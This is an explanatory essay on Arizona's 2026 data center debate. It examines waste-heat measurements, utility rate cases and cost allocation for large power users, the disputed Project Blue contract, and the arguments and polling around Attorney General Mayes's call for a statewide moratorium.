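David Sailor, Soroush Samareh Abolhassani and Eli Martin fitted temperature sensors to cars and drove them around four Phoenix-area data centers between 18 June and 25 October 2025. They used several cars at once, so that they could compare the air upwind of a building with the air downwind at the same time. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes the sites as mostly air-cooled and ranging from a 36-megawatt building in Mesa to a 169-megawatt campus in Chandler. The downwind air averaged 1.3 to 1.6 degrees warmer and reached a maximum of 4 degrees. The researchers could detect the warming up to a third of a mile away. (That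 is the farthest point at which they found any effect, not the distance at which they measured four degrees.)

The data are limited. The paper's abstract, which littlexsparkee quotes in *First field measurements show data center waste heat warms nearby neighborhoods*, lists only five drives across the four sites. According to Facilities Dive, Sailor called the results anecdotal and said they depended heavily on wind direction, wind speed and turbulence. Turbulence mixes more of the heat upward during the day than in the morning or overnight. He expects further measurements to show larger effects.

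The physical explanation is sound, though. The chillers blow out air 14 to 25 degrees warmer than the air around them. The Arizona Daily Star's *Study* (2026) reports Sailor's estimate that a large data center can give off 2,000 to 6,000 watts of heat per square meter, compared with about 1,000 from the sun. Even one degree of warming makes neighbors run their air conditioners more, which releases more heat and raises their bills. Warm nights are the greater danger to health, because people need cooler hours to recover from the day. Phoenix had 21 days in July 2025 when the temperature never fell below 85 degrees.

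A newer study seems at first to contradict this. Jiawei Jing, of the Makuhari Development Corporation in Japan, and colleagues used 13 years of satellite images to track ground temperatures around 12 data centers near Tokyo. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that nighttime ground warming across clusters of the data centers stayed below 0.3 degrees Celsius (about half a degree Fahrenheit). During the day, the ground was cooler than before because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced.

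But Jing and colleagues were testing a different claim, from an earlier satellite study that reported average warming of 2 degrees Celsius around data centers, with effects as far as 10 kilometers away. According to the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data center industry, that study also relied on land surface temperatures, and most of its "AI hyperscalers" were smaller facilities that predated the AI boom. Sailor's team measured air temperature, which is what residents feel, and only close to the buildings. Jing and colleagues accept that in dry climates the air can warm by up to 1 degree Celsius within a few hundred meters of concentrated vents. Sailor's averages, 0.7 to 0.9 degrees Celsius within 500 meters, are consistent with that.

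The heat argument is therefore sound for the streets next to a large air-cooled data center. Sailor thinks many such buildings together could warm Phoenix as a whole, but nobody has measured that.

Local governments can do a lot about the nearby heat without a statewide pause. They can require data centers to be farther from homes, as Tucson's new setbacks do, or require a strip of parkland between them. Sailor also suggests stronger fans that push the hot air higher before it spreads, and fewer decorative walls around rooftop equipment. He suggests evaporative cooling too, but that would bring back the water use that air cooling was meant to avoid.

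On-site power plants make it harder to choose a safe distance. Sailor estimates that a gas plant supplying 100 megawatts gives off another 70 to 100 megawatts as heat, though much of it leaves through tall stacks and may not reach street level. The Arizona Daily Star reports that a data center planned for the outskirts of Surprise, with its own gas turbines, would be just over 2,500 feet from the nearest homes. That is farther than the third of a mile (about 1,760 feet) at which Sailor's team could still detect warming, but none of the sites they measured was larger than 169 megawatts.

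## Her second reason: electricity demand and household bills

Mayes's other main reason for a pause was rising electricity bills. She argues that households are already paying for power that data centers use. The Corporation Commission, which sets most of the rates, says they are not. The two disagree about how utilities divide their costs.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

A utility spends much of its money up front on plants, lines and substations, then recovers the cost from customers over decades, along with a profit on its investment. If it has spare capacity, a large new customer takes on a share of those costs, and other customers' bills can fall. Salt River Project courted data centers after the Great Recession for this reason. If the utility has to build more, total costs rise, and the effect on other customers' bills depends on who pays for the new equipment.

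Regulators decide that in a rate case. The utility adds up its costs for a sample year, or test year, and asks to collect that amount plus a profit. A cost-of-service study then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and very large users. Fuel costs are fairly easy to divide according to how much electricity each class uses. The costs of plants and lines are harder to divide because the utility has to size them for the busiest hours, so studies often use each class's share of demand in those hours. In Arizona, an administrative law judge hears evidence under oath from the utility, the Commission's staff and other parties, then drafts a recommended order, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *What's next in the APS rate case* (2026). The commissioners can amend the draft before they vote.

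An example with invented numbers shows how much the method matters. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and its only customers are a million households, so each pays $1,000. Then a data center opens and accounts for a fifth of peak demand.

| What happens (invented numbers) | Fixed costs per year | Data center pays | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility has spare capacity and adds only a few lines | $1.05 billion | $210 million | $840 |
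| It builds a plant costing $400 million a year and divides all costs by peak demand | $1.4 billion | $280 million | $1,120 |
| It builds the same plant and charges its whole cost to the data center | $1.4 billion | $400 million | $1,000 |
| It builds the plant, but the data center never opens and owes nothing | $1.4 billion | $0 | $1,400 |
| The data center never opens, but its contract makes it pay 80 percent of the plant's cost | $1.4 billion | $320 million | $1,080 |

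In the example, when the utility divides all costs among customers in proportion to peak demand, the data center pays its share of the total, but household bills still rise by 12 percent. This is because new plants cost more than old ones, and averaging their costs spreads the difference over all customers. A utility can therefore truthfully say that a data center pays its full share even when the data center has raised household bills.

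The result for the canceled project is a worst case, because a real utility could sell some of the surplus power, and regulators can refuse to let it charge customers for a plant it should not have built.

Dividing costs according to peak demand has another weakness. A data center can automatically reschedule much of its computing, but a household cannot reschedule its air conditioning in July. Fortune (2026) reports that cryptocurrency miners in Texas learned to predict the peak hours and cut their use during them, and that data centers may be able to avoid a share of costs similarly. If they cut back reliably, the utility may need fewer plants, which helps everyone. But they could still use large amounts of electricity at other times without paying any of the costs based on peak demand.

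### The Arizona Public Service case

Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electricity provider, applied in June 2025 to collect another $579.5 million a year, a net increase of 13.99 percent. Hobbick (2025), in *Direct Testimony of Jessica E. Hobbick*, explained on the company's behalf how it would divide that amount among customers. Households would pay 14.6 percent more, small businesses 6.7 percent more and the extra-large class 29.5 percent more. An APS spokesperson told Phoenix New Times that data centers would pay about 45 percent more. The figure for the extra-large class is presumably lower because it averages data centers with other very large customers. *Asleep at the Switch* (2026), a report by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the increase, estimates that APS's request would add $240 a year to the average household's bill.

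APS has given reasons for seeking higher rates that have little to do with data centers. Axios' *APS seeks 14% rate hike; Mayes calls it 'outrageous'* (2025) lists fire-resistant equipment, wildfire warning technology and power plant upgrades, and KNAU's *APS* (2026) adds that some transformers cost almost 90 percent more than before. These explanations don't quantify the data centers' share of the increase.

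Mayes joined the case in September 2025. She argues that APS could manage with a 3 percent increase and that ordinary customers are subsidizing large ones. She told KNAU that "it's not fair for corporate America to ask average Arizonans" to pay for its data centers. APS replied that an increase that small would threaten reliability, and that its plan already raises rates substantially for data centers while offsetting costs for families (KNAU, 2026).

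APS's cost study points to a subsidy in the other direction. According to Hobbick, many households pay less than it costs to serve them, and the smallest users on one fixed-price plan would need an increase of nearly 40 percent to cover their costs. APS proposed to close the gap gradually, limiting each residential class's increase to 1.25 times the average increase.

But the study allocates costs from 2024, and Mayes is partly concerned about plants that APS has yet to build. The company's own testimony supports this concern. Moe (2025), in *Jamie Moe Direct Testimony 2025 Rate Case*, told the Commission that growth was concentrated among a few large customers, especially data centers, and that "new approaches to cost allocation are necessary to mitigate cost shifts". APS wants to charge the cost of new generation directly to the classes whose growth requires it, as when the data center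 in the example pays for the whole plant. It also wants to change large customers' minimum bills. If existing rates already protected households from the cost of growth, APS would not need to make these changes.

APS also wants a formula that would adjust its rates every year without a full rate case. APS's *Understanding Formula Rates* argues that annual reviews would keep costs driven by data centers off other customers' bills. Paul Alvarez, a consultant who testified for AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, disagreed. He said that having to wait for a new rate case before charging more gives utilities a reason to control spending. Both effects are plausible, because annual reviews would let APS bill data centers sooner for the costs they cause and bill all customers sooner for its other costs.

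Almost three dozen outside parties took part in the APS rate case hearing, where the rate for large users was one of the main issues, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026). The judge issued a recommended decision on 27 November 2026, and the Commission is due to vote on 17 December, according to Sult (2026), in *APS Rate Case Draft Decision Proposes Rejecting Solar Fee Increase*. Blasius (2026), in *APS electrical rate case nears decision*, reported on 27 November that the requested increases of about 14 percent for households and 45 percent for extra-large users were still under consideration. The vote will come before the two Democrats who won Commission seats in November take office.

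### The Tucson Electric Power case

Tucson Electric Power asked in 2025 for a 13 percent rate increase, which some accounts round up to 14. *TEP rate case* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 a judge recommended an order that would have raised average residential bills by 11.2 percent. The Commission amended the order and approved it by four votes to one on 17 November.

The exact increase is still uncertain. Chenoweth (2026), in *Arizona Corporation Commission must put Arizonans first*, puts it at more than 9 percent, and AZPM's *Arizona's utilities regulators grant Tucson Electric Power a nearly 10% rate hike* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure. *Regulators approve TEP rate increase and yearly rate reviews* (De Leon, 2026) explains the numbers best. Before the final amendments, Tucson Electric Power estimated that the average household's monthly bill would rise by $12.93,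 or 9.4 percent, to about $151. The Residential Utility Consumer Office, a state agency that represents households, expected most households' bills to rise by more than 11 percent. The utility must file new estimates that reflect the amendments.

The Commission also let Tucson Electric Power adjust its rates every year, subject to a vote each time. Mayes's office backed an unsuccessful proposal to reject that system. A group of large business customers warned that the utility had asked federal regulators for a 55 percent increase in its transmission rates, and that the increase would go straight into the first annual adjustment.

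This increase is a poor example of data centers raising household bills. It covers costs through the end of 2024, before the utility served any large data center. In the Arizona Daily Independent's *Arizona Utilities Say Data Centers Won't Raise Electric Bills*, a company spokesperson said that the utility's existing data center customers each needed less than one megawatt. Project Blue's first phase will need 286 megawatts. Tucson residents will pay more next year with or without a pause on new data centers.

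Mayes's office did use the case to seek protection against later costs by proposing a special rate for data centers. The utility objected that the evidence in the case did not support one. The commissioners instead voted unanimously to give the parties 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to propose a date for the utility to study the cost of serving very large customers. In her office's *Attorney General Mayes Calls Corporation Commission's Green Light for TEP's Rate Hike*, Mayes called the decision a poor outcome for customers.

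### The Commission's case that large users already pay

In April 2025 Kevin Thompson, then the Commission's chairman, opened a docket, or formal inquiry, into how utilities should charge data centers. *ACC Addresses Data Center Development; Ensure Customers are Financially Protected* (Garcia, 2025) quotes him saying the industry was already "paying its fair share" of new power plants and lines under existing rates. But he wanted to review the rules because demand was growing so fast.

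The Commission relies on tariffs and energy supply agreements. A tariff is a public schedule of prices and terms for every customer of a given type. An energy supply agreement can add a deposit, a minimum payment or a requirement to pay for a substation. Utilities can use either to reduce the risk that a plant gets built for a data center that never opens. Salt River Project, whose own elected board sets its rates, requires data centers above 20 megawatts to pay for 80 percent of their forecast peak demand over 15 years, according to the Arizona Daily Independent. APS's *Data Centers* describes long-term contracts under which data centers would cover the cost of the infrastructure built for them.

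The Commission held a workshop on large customers on 16 April 2026, with presentations from utilities, consumer advocates, power producers, the data center industry and the Goldwater Institute. Everyone there, including the data center companies, agreed that large users should pay all the costs they cause, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Chairman Myers* (2026). Nick Myers, who had succeeded Thompson as chairman, argued that with the right tariffs and contracts, data centers could lower other customers' rates. In principle, this can happen when the utility has spare capacity, or when a data center pays for everything built to serve it and also contributes to the existing system's costs.

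Spare capacity is now scarce. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) reported that large customers had requested more power from APS and Salt River Project than the utilities could supply. Statewide, data centers had more than 2,000 megawatts of capacity in operation and another 10,600 planned. Tucson Electric Power had one project under contract, others that might need about 800 megawatts, and speculative requests for 8,000 to 10,000 more. Most of the speculative projects may never be built, so a utility that built for all of them would leave its customers with a lot of unused equipment. But a utility could run short if it waited for certainty.

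The workshop also weakened the claim that existing rules are enough. According to the Commission itself, participants agreed that the state needed new or improved energy policies. They discussed a standard statewide tariff for large users, which would work alongside individual contracts. Thompson wanted a second workshop on definitions, planning and connection fees.

The docket does not appear to have produced a statewide rule since then. The closest step has been the November instruction to propose a date for studying Tucson Electric Power's largest customers. A week earlier, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson, who cast the only vote against that utility's increase, came close to conceding the problem. *Arizona's longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets* (Howland, 2026) quotes her as saying that regulators had promised for years that growth would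 pay for growth, and that "customers are asking for proof".

### Mayes's challenge to the Project Blue contract

Secret terms make proof particularly hard to get, and that was part of Mayes's complaint about Project Blue. On 10 December 2025 the Commission approved an energy supply agreement between Tucson Electric Power and Humphrey's Peak Power, an affiliate of Beale. Mayes asked the Commission to reopen the decision.

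Arizona's constitution gives the Commission full power over rates, and Mayes's main legal argument was that it cannot hand that power to private companies. According to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval*, a provision in the agreement lets the utility and the data center depart from the approved tariff and set their own rates. The agreement does not make clear whether the Commission would have to review such a change. If she is right about the provision, the approval would be unlawful even if Beale paid a fair price.

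Mayes also objected to the secrecy and speed of the approval. Much of the agreement was redacted, and the Commission approved it without a full hearing in which outsiders such as the City of Tucson could cross-examine the utility. She argued that the commissioners therefore did not know the agreement's full effect on other customers, who could end up paying for new generating capacity. She asked for an evidentiary hearing in which the state and the city would be parties and could obtain documents, question witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas.

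The Commission refused. Mayes complained that its reply did not address the rate-setting allegation and offered only a "conclusory statement that the ESA [energy supply agreement] is great." She announced that her office was preparing an appeal (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Plans to Appeal ACC Decision*). The announcement gives no court or filing date, and there seems to have been no public ruling on the contract by early December 2026. The Commission still listed the project as under contract in April, and construction has continued.

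Tucson Electric Power told the commissioners in November that Project Blue was paying all of its own substation costs. But a substation only connects the site to the grid, and Mayes was asking about the power plants that supply it, which can cost far more. The agreement may well cover those too, but outsiders cannot check while the relevant terms are hidden. Both the Commission's assurance and Mayes's warning of "massive price hikes" are therefore hard to test.

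A hearing would have helped even if the Commission had approved the same contract. Parties in a rate case can often examine confidential figures under a protective order, which keeps trade secrets from competitors while letting opponents check the calculations. The Commission could hold such hearings on future agreements without stopping construction.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump offered a federal response to the same problem in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. On 4 March, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Oracle and Amazon Web Services signed his Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to Cronkite News (2026), they promised to build, bring or buy the new power they need, and to pay for upgrades to the lines that deliver it and for power reserved for them, even if they don't use it. They also made broader promises to invest in local jobs and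 to support the grid and community resilience.

The promises about power cover the main risks fairly well. In the example, a data center that kept them would pay for its own power plant and continue paying even if its computers sat idle. The difficulty is getting companies to keep them. The Arizona Corporation Commission has described the pledge as an executive order that "requires" companies to guarantee household costs. Tom Prezelski of Rural Arizona Action, an advocacy group, told Cronkite News that the president could not enforce any of it, and that the important decisions belonged to the Corporation Commission and other state and local bodies.

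Neither Beale nor the developers of Arizona's three largest planned data centers, Vermaland, Tract and EdgeCore Digital Infrastructure, had signed the pledge. The signatories run AI models and cloud services, while Vermaland, Tract and EdgeCore prepare sites or buildings for other companies. If a signatory moved into one of their projects, its promises would presumably apply there, but a developer can seek power long before it has a tenant. Vermaland's project near Eloy was then planned at three gigawatts, more than all the data center capacity operating in the state. The project's opponents said Vermaland had no obligation to pay for the grid expansion it would need.

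Hobbs's office called the pledge "interesting in concept" but said there were too many unknowns to assess it. At the April workshop, the Commission discussed aligning state policy with the pledge. A tariff with the same terms would be much stronger because it would apply to all of the utility's large customers, including companies that hadn't signed the pledge.

### What has reached household bills so far

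The most direct estimate of a subsidy comes from an analysis of APS data by 12News, a Phoenix television station. It found that about $587 million in costs tied to data centers and other large users may have shifted to households and smaller businesses between 2023 and 2025, according to Climate Power's *ACC Chair Kevin Thompson's Industry Ties Raise Questions* (2026). Climate Power is a campaign group and published this summary five days before Thompson lost his seat. Mayes has asked the Commission to investigate, according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Arizona Corporation Commission to Investigate*.

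That works out at about $196 million a year, or nearly 5 percent of the revenue from which APS calculated its requested increase. Spread evenly over the company's 1.5 million customers, it would be about $130 each a year. A typical household would probably pay less, because small businesses use more power. If the estimate is right, the subsidy is noticeable on a bill but smaller than the $240 that the pending increase would add. The total also includes large users other than data centers, and it depends on how one divides the cost of shared plants, which APS and Mayes disagree about.

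Other evidence is weaker. An opinion article in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) noted that commercial use of APS power had recently grown by 17.4 percent, largely because of data centers, while total household use stayed fairly flat. Homeowners' average rates nevertheless rose by 11.2 percent from 2023 to 2025, nearly twice the increase for businesses. This pattern would appear if households were subsidizing data centers, but also if regulators were slowly raising household rates that had been below cost, as APS maintains they were.

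The longer record does not show an obvious effect either. Arizona's average electricity price rose by 24 percent between 2012 and 2023, according to E&E News' *How Arizona's AG is taking on rising electricity prices*. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same years, so electricity became slightly cheaper in real terms during the first decade of the state's data center tax break. The Sierra Club reports that annual bills have risen much faster recently, by 35 percent over five years, but bills also rise when hot summers make people use more power.

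Some opponents of the APS increase think data centers are a distraction. *Arizona Corporation Commission Could Saddle Ratepayers with 14% Rate Hikes*, from the conservative Arizona Free Enterprise Club, blames costly clean energy commitments instead. The group is probably right that data centers do not explain most of the request, given how much else APS is paying for, but that does not settle who should pay for the next power plants.

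Mayes therefore has a stronger case about future bills than past ones. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, projects that data centers could use more than 20 percent of Arizona's power by 2030, Cronkite News reports. Such forecasts are uncertain because of speculative requests like those in Tucson. But the contracts that utilities sign in the next year or two will determine who pays for the equipment built to meet this demand, whether or not the demand arrives.

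A pause could keep utilities from signing those contracts before the rules are ready, but only if it covered power agreements as well as zoning. The Commission could achieve much of this on its own by refusing to approve new agreements until it has a tariff that charges large users for the power plants they require.

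## Who objected in September 2026, and why

Few who objected to Mayes's call denied that data centers strain Arizona's water and power supplies. Most argued that a statewide pause would cost too much or that narrower rules would work better. The main exception was President Trump, who saw no good reason to oppose a data center anywhere.

### The Offline Pledge

The Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry, a business lobby, responded to Mayes on 1 September with a joke pledge. *Arizona Chamber introduces 'Arizona Offline Pledge' amid calls for data center moratorium* (2026) invited supporters of a moratorium to give up social media, AI, streaming, online banking, digital payments, cloud storage, GPS navigation, video calls and telehealth. Courtney Coolidge, the Chamber's executive vice president, said that anyone who wanted a moratorium on data centers should be willing to live without "all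 the modern conveniences they make possible".

That doesn't follow, because a pause on new data centers would leave the existing ones running. A driver can want a pause on new freeways and still use the old ones. Most online services also don't need servers in the same state as their users, so an Arizonan's bank may well keep its records in Virginia.

The Chamber can answer that people use more of these services every year, which requires new capacity. This is true, but a pause would take a long time to affect the services, because large data centers take years to build and a pause on approvals would not stop those already under construction. Online banking and GPS also explain little of the expected growth. Developers plan another 10,600 megawatts in Arizona, about five times what operates there now, and much of that is probably for AI.

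A better version of the argument is that a pause would be unfair to other states, which would put up with the buildings while Arizonans went on using AI and streaming video. If every state paused construction, those services would eventually suffer. But Arizona already hosts more data centers than most states. It ranks seventh in data centers built or planned, although it is 14th in population.

The Chamber also called the proposal a "blanket moratorium", and Mayes had made that criticism easier by setting no minimum size for the data centers it would cover. Hospitals and emergency services rely on data centers, some of them small and local. A bill could protect these by setting a minimum size and including a few exemptions, as New York's order does.

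Coolidge later said that the Chamber had wanted to start a productive dialogue, and its press release also contained a more serious argument. She said that communities' concerns "shouldn't be dismissed", but that Arizona "has never responded to difficult growth challenges by simply stopping". But in June 2023 the state stopped approving new subdivisions around Phoenix that would rely on groundwater alone, because its own projections showed a shortage over the next century. Builders who already had approval could carry on. That halt was fairly similar to the one Mayes wants, and Governor Hobbs announced it.

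As examples of solving problems without a pause, the Chamber cited water-saving cooling and policies that make large power users pay for the equipment they need. Arizona developers are adopting water-saving cooling, but the payment policies are unfinished because the state still has no standard tariff for large users.

### Jobs, taxes and investment

Steven Zylstra, who speaks for the Arizona Technology Council, makes a fuller economic case for the industry in *A data center moratorium isn't a retreat*. He wrote before Mayes's call, and the "moratorium" in his title is the tax-break pause, which he accepts as a chance to review the policy. He credits data centers with billions of dollars in private investment since 2013, thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of permanent well-paid ones and plenty of work for local contractors and suppliers. He adds that chipmaking, defense, bioscience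 and other industries in the state depend on data centers.

The permanent jobs are the weakest part of this case. If Zylstra's "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the 83 developments that have used the tax break average about a dozen permanent jobs each at most, though he may have been speaking loosely. He also writes that the tax break came with job-creation thresholds, but the statute sets no minimum number of jobs. In Imperial County, California, across the Colorado River from Yuma, one developer promises 2,500 construction jobs but only 100 permanent ones, according to the news site Piedmont Exedra.

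Construction jobs count too, even if each lasts only a year or two, because crews can move from site to site as long as new projects keep coming. Under a pause on approvals, crews would finish their current projects and then face a gap in work. A one-year gap might do little harm, since the tax rush in June suggests that developers have a lot of work lined up. An open-ended pause like the one Mayes described is riskier, because contractors and investors can't plan around it.

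Tax revenue is a better argument than jobs. The Imperial County developer expects to generate $28.7 million a year in taxes, plus an initial $72.5 million in sales tax. In late August, Gavin Baker, a prominent investor, published a six-part case for data centers, which Nvidia's chief executive helped spread. Baker's best example, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), is Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local property-tax base. He argues that such revenue can outweigh the sales taxes states give up.

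An Arizona city might do less well than those figures suggest, because a data center with a state certificate pays no sales tax on its equipment. But Glendale expects $14.4 million a year from Project Eagle, which is a lot of money for a city. Glendale keeps that money, while any cost the utility shifts to households is spread across customers well beyond the city. A council can therefore approve a project that helps its own budget but leaves the state worse off.

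Baker's case also depends on conditions that no statewide rule in Arizona guarantees. He thinks new projects should have to use closed-loop cooling and recycled water, and he relies on special rates and agreements to make data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need. He and Mayes agree on much of what good rules would look like, but they disagree about whether to keep approving data centers while the state writes them.

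In a letter, 65 business leaders raised concerns about ending the tax break and also asked the state for more clarity on the industry's energy costs and economic impact (Edelen, *Business coalition challenges Hobbs on data center policy changes*). Those are mostly the figures a plan would need, and the state could collect them with or without a pause. If it had already done so, the objection about lost investment would have been easier to weigh.

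### Trump's post

Trump posted his "golden goose" message on Truth Social on the morning of 31 August, addressing communities across the country rather than answering Mayes. He wrote that places that accepted data centers would be "successful and rich, with far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* (2026), he added that plenty of other places wanted them and that if Americans killed the golden goose, they would have only themselves to blame.

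A city can oppose a data center because it has decided that it has enough of one industry, or that it would rather use the land and power for another. He claimed that only a wish to be "backwards and poor" could explain opposition, but Chandler rejected a data center in 2025 and still has Intel's chip factories and the data centers it approved earlier.

The warning that developers will go elsewhere deserves more attention, because Arizona spent a decade competing for them. The cost of a pause depends on whether they wait or leave, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. But other states may not be much more welcoming. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61 percent of U.S. adults oppose new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March. It also says that Texas, a major competitor for the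 industry, had joined New York in pausing permits for large data centers.

Trump's post was awkward for his own side. *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts the industry's importance to the economy with Republicans' reluctance to be associated with it. According to Axios, Republicans in closely fought states had spent weeks adjusting their positions on data centers, and 54 percent of Republicans in the Annenberg survey opposed a data center in their own community. Build American AI, an advocacy group, was preparing to spend $50 million on a gentler defense of data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. News From The States reported that Trump's two sons had invested in companies behind data centers.

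### Hobbs's alternative

Hobbs rejected a statewide pause at a press conference on 3 September. "I don't think a statewide moratorium is the answer," she said, according to *Gov. Hobbs won't pause Arizona data center development* (2026), a news report reposted by the property firm Orion Investment Real Estate. She said data centers made sense in some places and were an important part of the high-tech economy the state was building, but that they needed to operate sustainably, pay for themselves and not raise other people's utility bills.

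In Arizona Capitol Times' *To build or not to build?* (2026), Hobbs's spokesman, Christian Slater, said that instead of a pause, she wants to end the tax break permanently, make data centers pay their fair share for water and stop their energy use from raising bills. Priest (2026), in *Legislature sees bipartisan support for new data center regulation*, reported that in January she had already proposed repealing the tax break and charging a water fee, and had said "we're not telling cities what they can or can't do".

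Ending the tax break would save money and discourage some projects, but slowly. A pause already blocks new applications for the tax break until mid-2029, and hundreds of developments could still benefit for years from earlier applications, according to KJZZ's *Agency received flood of applications ahead of pause* (2026). A repeal also wouldn't stop a company willing to build without the exemption.

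If a water fee covered only water used on site, a developer could avoid most of it by switching to air cooling, as Project Blue's developer did. A fee that also counted the water used to generate a data center's power would be fairer, but Arizona would first need better records from its power plants.

Hobbs has the least control over electricity bills. Like Mayes, she can press the Corporation Commission and Salt River Project for better terms, but she doesn't set their rates. Her plan therefore depends on other officials nearly as much as Mayes's does, and utilities can keep signing contracts in the meantime.

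Still, her approach has advantages. It would make data centers pay more of their costs wherever they were built, and let projects go ahead where water and power were available and residents wanted them. It also avoids the hard decision of which half-approved projects to stop. If the legislature and the Commission adopted all three measures soon, there would be much less reason for a pause.

Hobbs had defended the tax-break pause with an argument much like Mayes's. She said the state could use the time to examine its policies and work on new ones with local communities. "I don't have all the answers right now," she told ABC15, and she said the pause gave the state a chance to find them. She could fairly reply to Mayes that suspending a subsidy does less damage than suspending approvals. But her own resiliency office found that communities were "overwhelmed" by the number and size of proposed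 data centers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. Ending a tax break does little to help county planners who already have many applications to review.

Her Republican opponent in the November election, Congressman Andy Biggs, took a similar position and also promised to repeal the tax break. His running mate, Sine Kerr, said they would not support an outright moratorium and would rather leave the decision to local communities. Neither major-party candidate for governor therefore supported a statewide pause. The disagreement among Democrats continued after the campaign. In *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona’s new Democratic trifecta*, Priest (2026) expected it to cause friction early in the new term.

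### The charge of electioneering

Coolidge also accused Mayes of playing politics. She told the Arizona Capitol Times that data centers were polling badly across the country, and that in an election season it was "politically expedient to say these things when you know there's legitimate concerns". She predicted that serious policy would come after the election, as a compromise between building everything and building nothing.

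The timing supports the objection that Mayes's call was politically motivated. She was running for re-election after winning her first term by 280 votes. She made the call nine weeks before the vote and five days after a poll showed that most Arizona voters agreed with her about new data centers. She had probably thought about at least some of this.

But Mayes's disputes with the utilities and the Commission began in September 2025, and she was still pursuing a moratorium after the election. She probably believed in the policy and also saw that it was popular. Her motives don't affect whether a pause would protect anyone's water or electricity bill. Coolidge herself called the underlying concerns legitimate.

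If Mayes's call was a campaign tactic, the Democratic candidates for the Corporation Commission, Clara Pratte and Jonathon Hill, had not yet adopted it in September. Pratte and Hill, who both went on to win, instead promised to "demand strict rules" against "reckless, AI-driven development" that drained water and raised household bills. Their position was sensible because the Commission has a say over power contracts but not zoning, and its members have to judge individual cases on the evidence.

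Their Republican opponents were friendlier to the industry. At the April workshop, more than four months before Mayes's call, Kevin Thompson, the commissioner who had opened the inquiry into data center rates, said it wasn't realistic to "bury our heads in the sand and simply say no". That is a fair objection to a permanent ban and to Mayes's remark that data centers don't belong in a desert, but a weaker one against a pause that ends with a plan. Thompson had drawn criticism because his government relations firm, Broadmore Consulting, represented a data center client. Ralph Heap, the other Republican candidate, had said in May that he would support data center growth to help the United States lead in AI.

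### What the Noble poll measured

Noble Predictive Insights, a Phoenix firm, conducted the poll of 1,040 registered Arizona voters from 10 to 13 August 2026. The firm's *Arizona Voters Want the Brakes Put on New Data Centers* (2026) reports two main questions. The first was whether voters supported or opposed building more large data centers in Arizona. The second was whether the state should limit further development because of water use, electricity demand and infrastructure costs, or encourage it because of potential investment and tax revenue.

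| Group | Oppose more large data centers | Support them | Limit development | Encourage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters | 57% | 30% | 61% | 18% |
| Republicans | 46% | 42% | 54% | 27% |
| Trump-first Republicans | 37% | 49% | 51% | 32% |

The overall opposition figure comes from the Arizona Capitol Times. "Trump-first" Republicans, who put Trump ahead of the party, favored more data centers on the first question and limits on the second, so some evidently wanted both. A cap on the size or number of data centers can still allow new ones.

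The second question may have made limits sound slightly more attractive than they would in a campaign, because it gave voters three drawbacks and two benefits and did not list jobs among the benefits. Still, the wording alone cannot explain a 43-point gap, and limits had majority support in every party and in urban, suburban and rural areas. Opponents of new data centers also felt more strongly than supporters, with 35 percent of voters strongly opposed and 9 percent strongly in favor.

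Noble recruited respondents from an opt-in online panel and weighted them to match the state's registered voters. The stated margin of error, about 3 points, is a little low for that kind of sample, because people who volunteer for surveys may differ from other voters in ways that weighting doesn't correct. This matters for the close result among Republicans on the first question but makes little difference to the statewide totals.

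Noble's published results include no question about a moratorium. A voter who wants limits might prefer Hobbs's fees, bigger setbacks from homes or a ban on evaporative cooling. Opposing new large data centers sounds closer to supporting a pause, but a person can dislike a project without wanting the legislature to block data centers statewide. Support for Mayes's proposal could be well below 57 percent, or somewhat above it if voters see a temporary pause as a mild limit.

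The same voters trusted Hobbs over Biggs to manage data center growth, by 39 to 30 percent, and neither Hobbs nor Biggs backed a moratorium. Noble finished interviewing before the Interior Department announced the Colorado River cuts on 21 August and before Mayes called for a pause, so the poll can't show whether the cuts or her call changed anyone's mind.

A national survey of 2,533 registered voters, which Noble conducted the same week for the news service The Center Square, had a similar gap. In it, 68 percent said communities should be able to limit data centers that strain local resources, while 22 percent said communities should accept those trade-offs. Kerr said she preferred such local limits to a statewide moratorium.

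Cynthia Zwick, who directs the Residential Utility Consumer Office, blamed the backlash on poor communication by developers, utilities and elected officials. She told the Arizona Capitol Times that people know the technology benefits them, but that nobody has shared the facts with them openly. More openness would help, though it might not win many people over. In Noble's poll, Republicans moved toward limits when costs and benefits were mentioned together.

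### Yuma County

People in Yuma County, in the state's southwestern corner, were arguing about data centers months before Mayes's call. On 10 April the Greater Yuma Economic Development Corporation held a meeting where local officials heard presentations on data centers. The organizers had not planned to admit the public but did so after residents gathered outside to protest, according to KAWC (2026), a local public radio station. Supporters of data centers cited jobs and local revenue.

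Tim Dunn, a Republican state senator from the area, responded to Mayes on 2 September. He opposed stopping development entirely. *State Sen. Tim Dunn weighs in on data center debate* (Vargas, 2026) quotes him as saying "we don't need all of them", but he said Arizona needs some to grow its economy and support AI and other industries. He also said lawmakers were already working on the demand for water and power, and on how to keep data centers from shifting costs to other consumers.

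Mayes would need legislators like Dunn to pass a bipartisan bill, and he agreed with much of her account of the problem. He might vote for a law that protected households from higher bills, or perhaps for a short pause limited to the largest projects, but her call for an open-ended pause gave him an easy reason to object.
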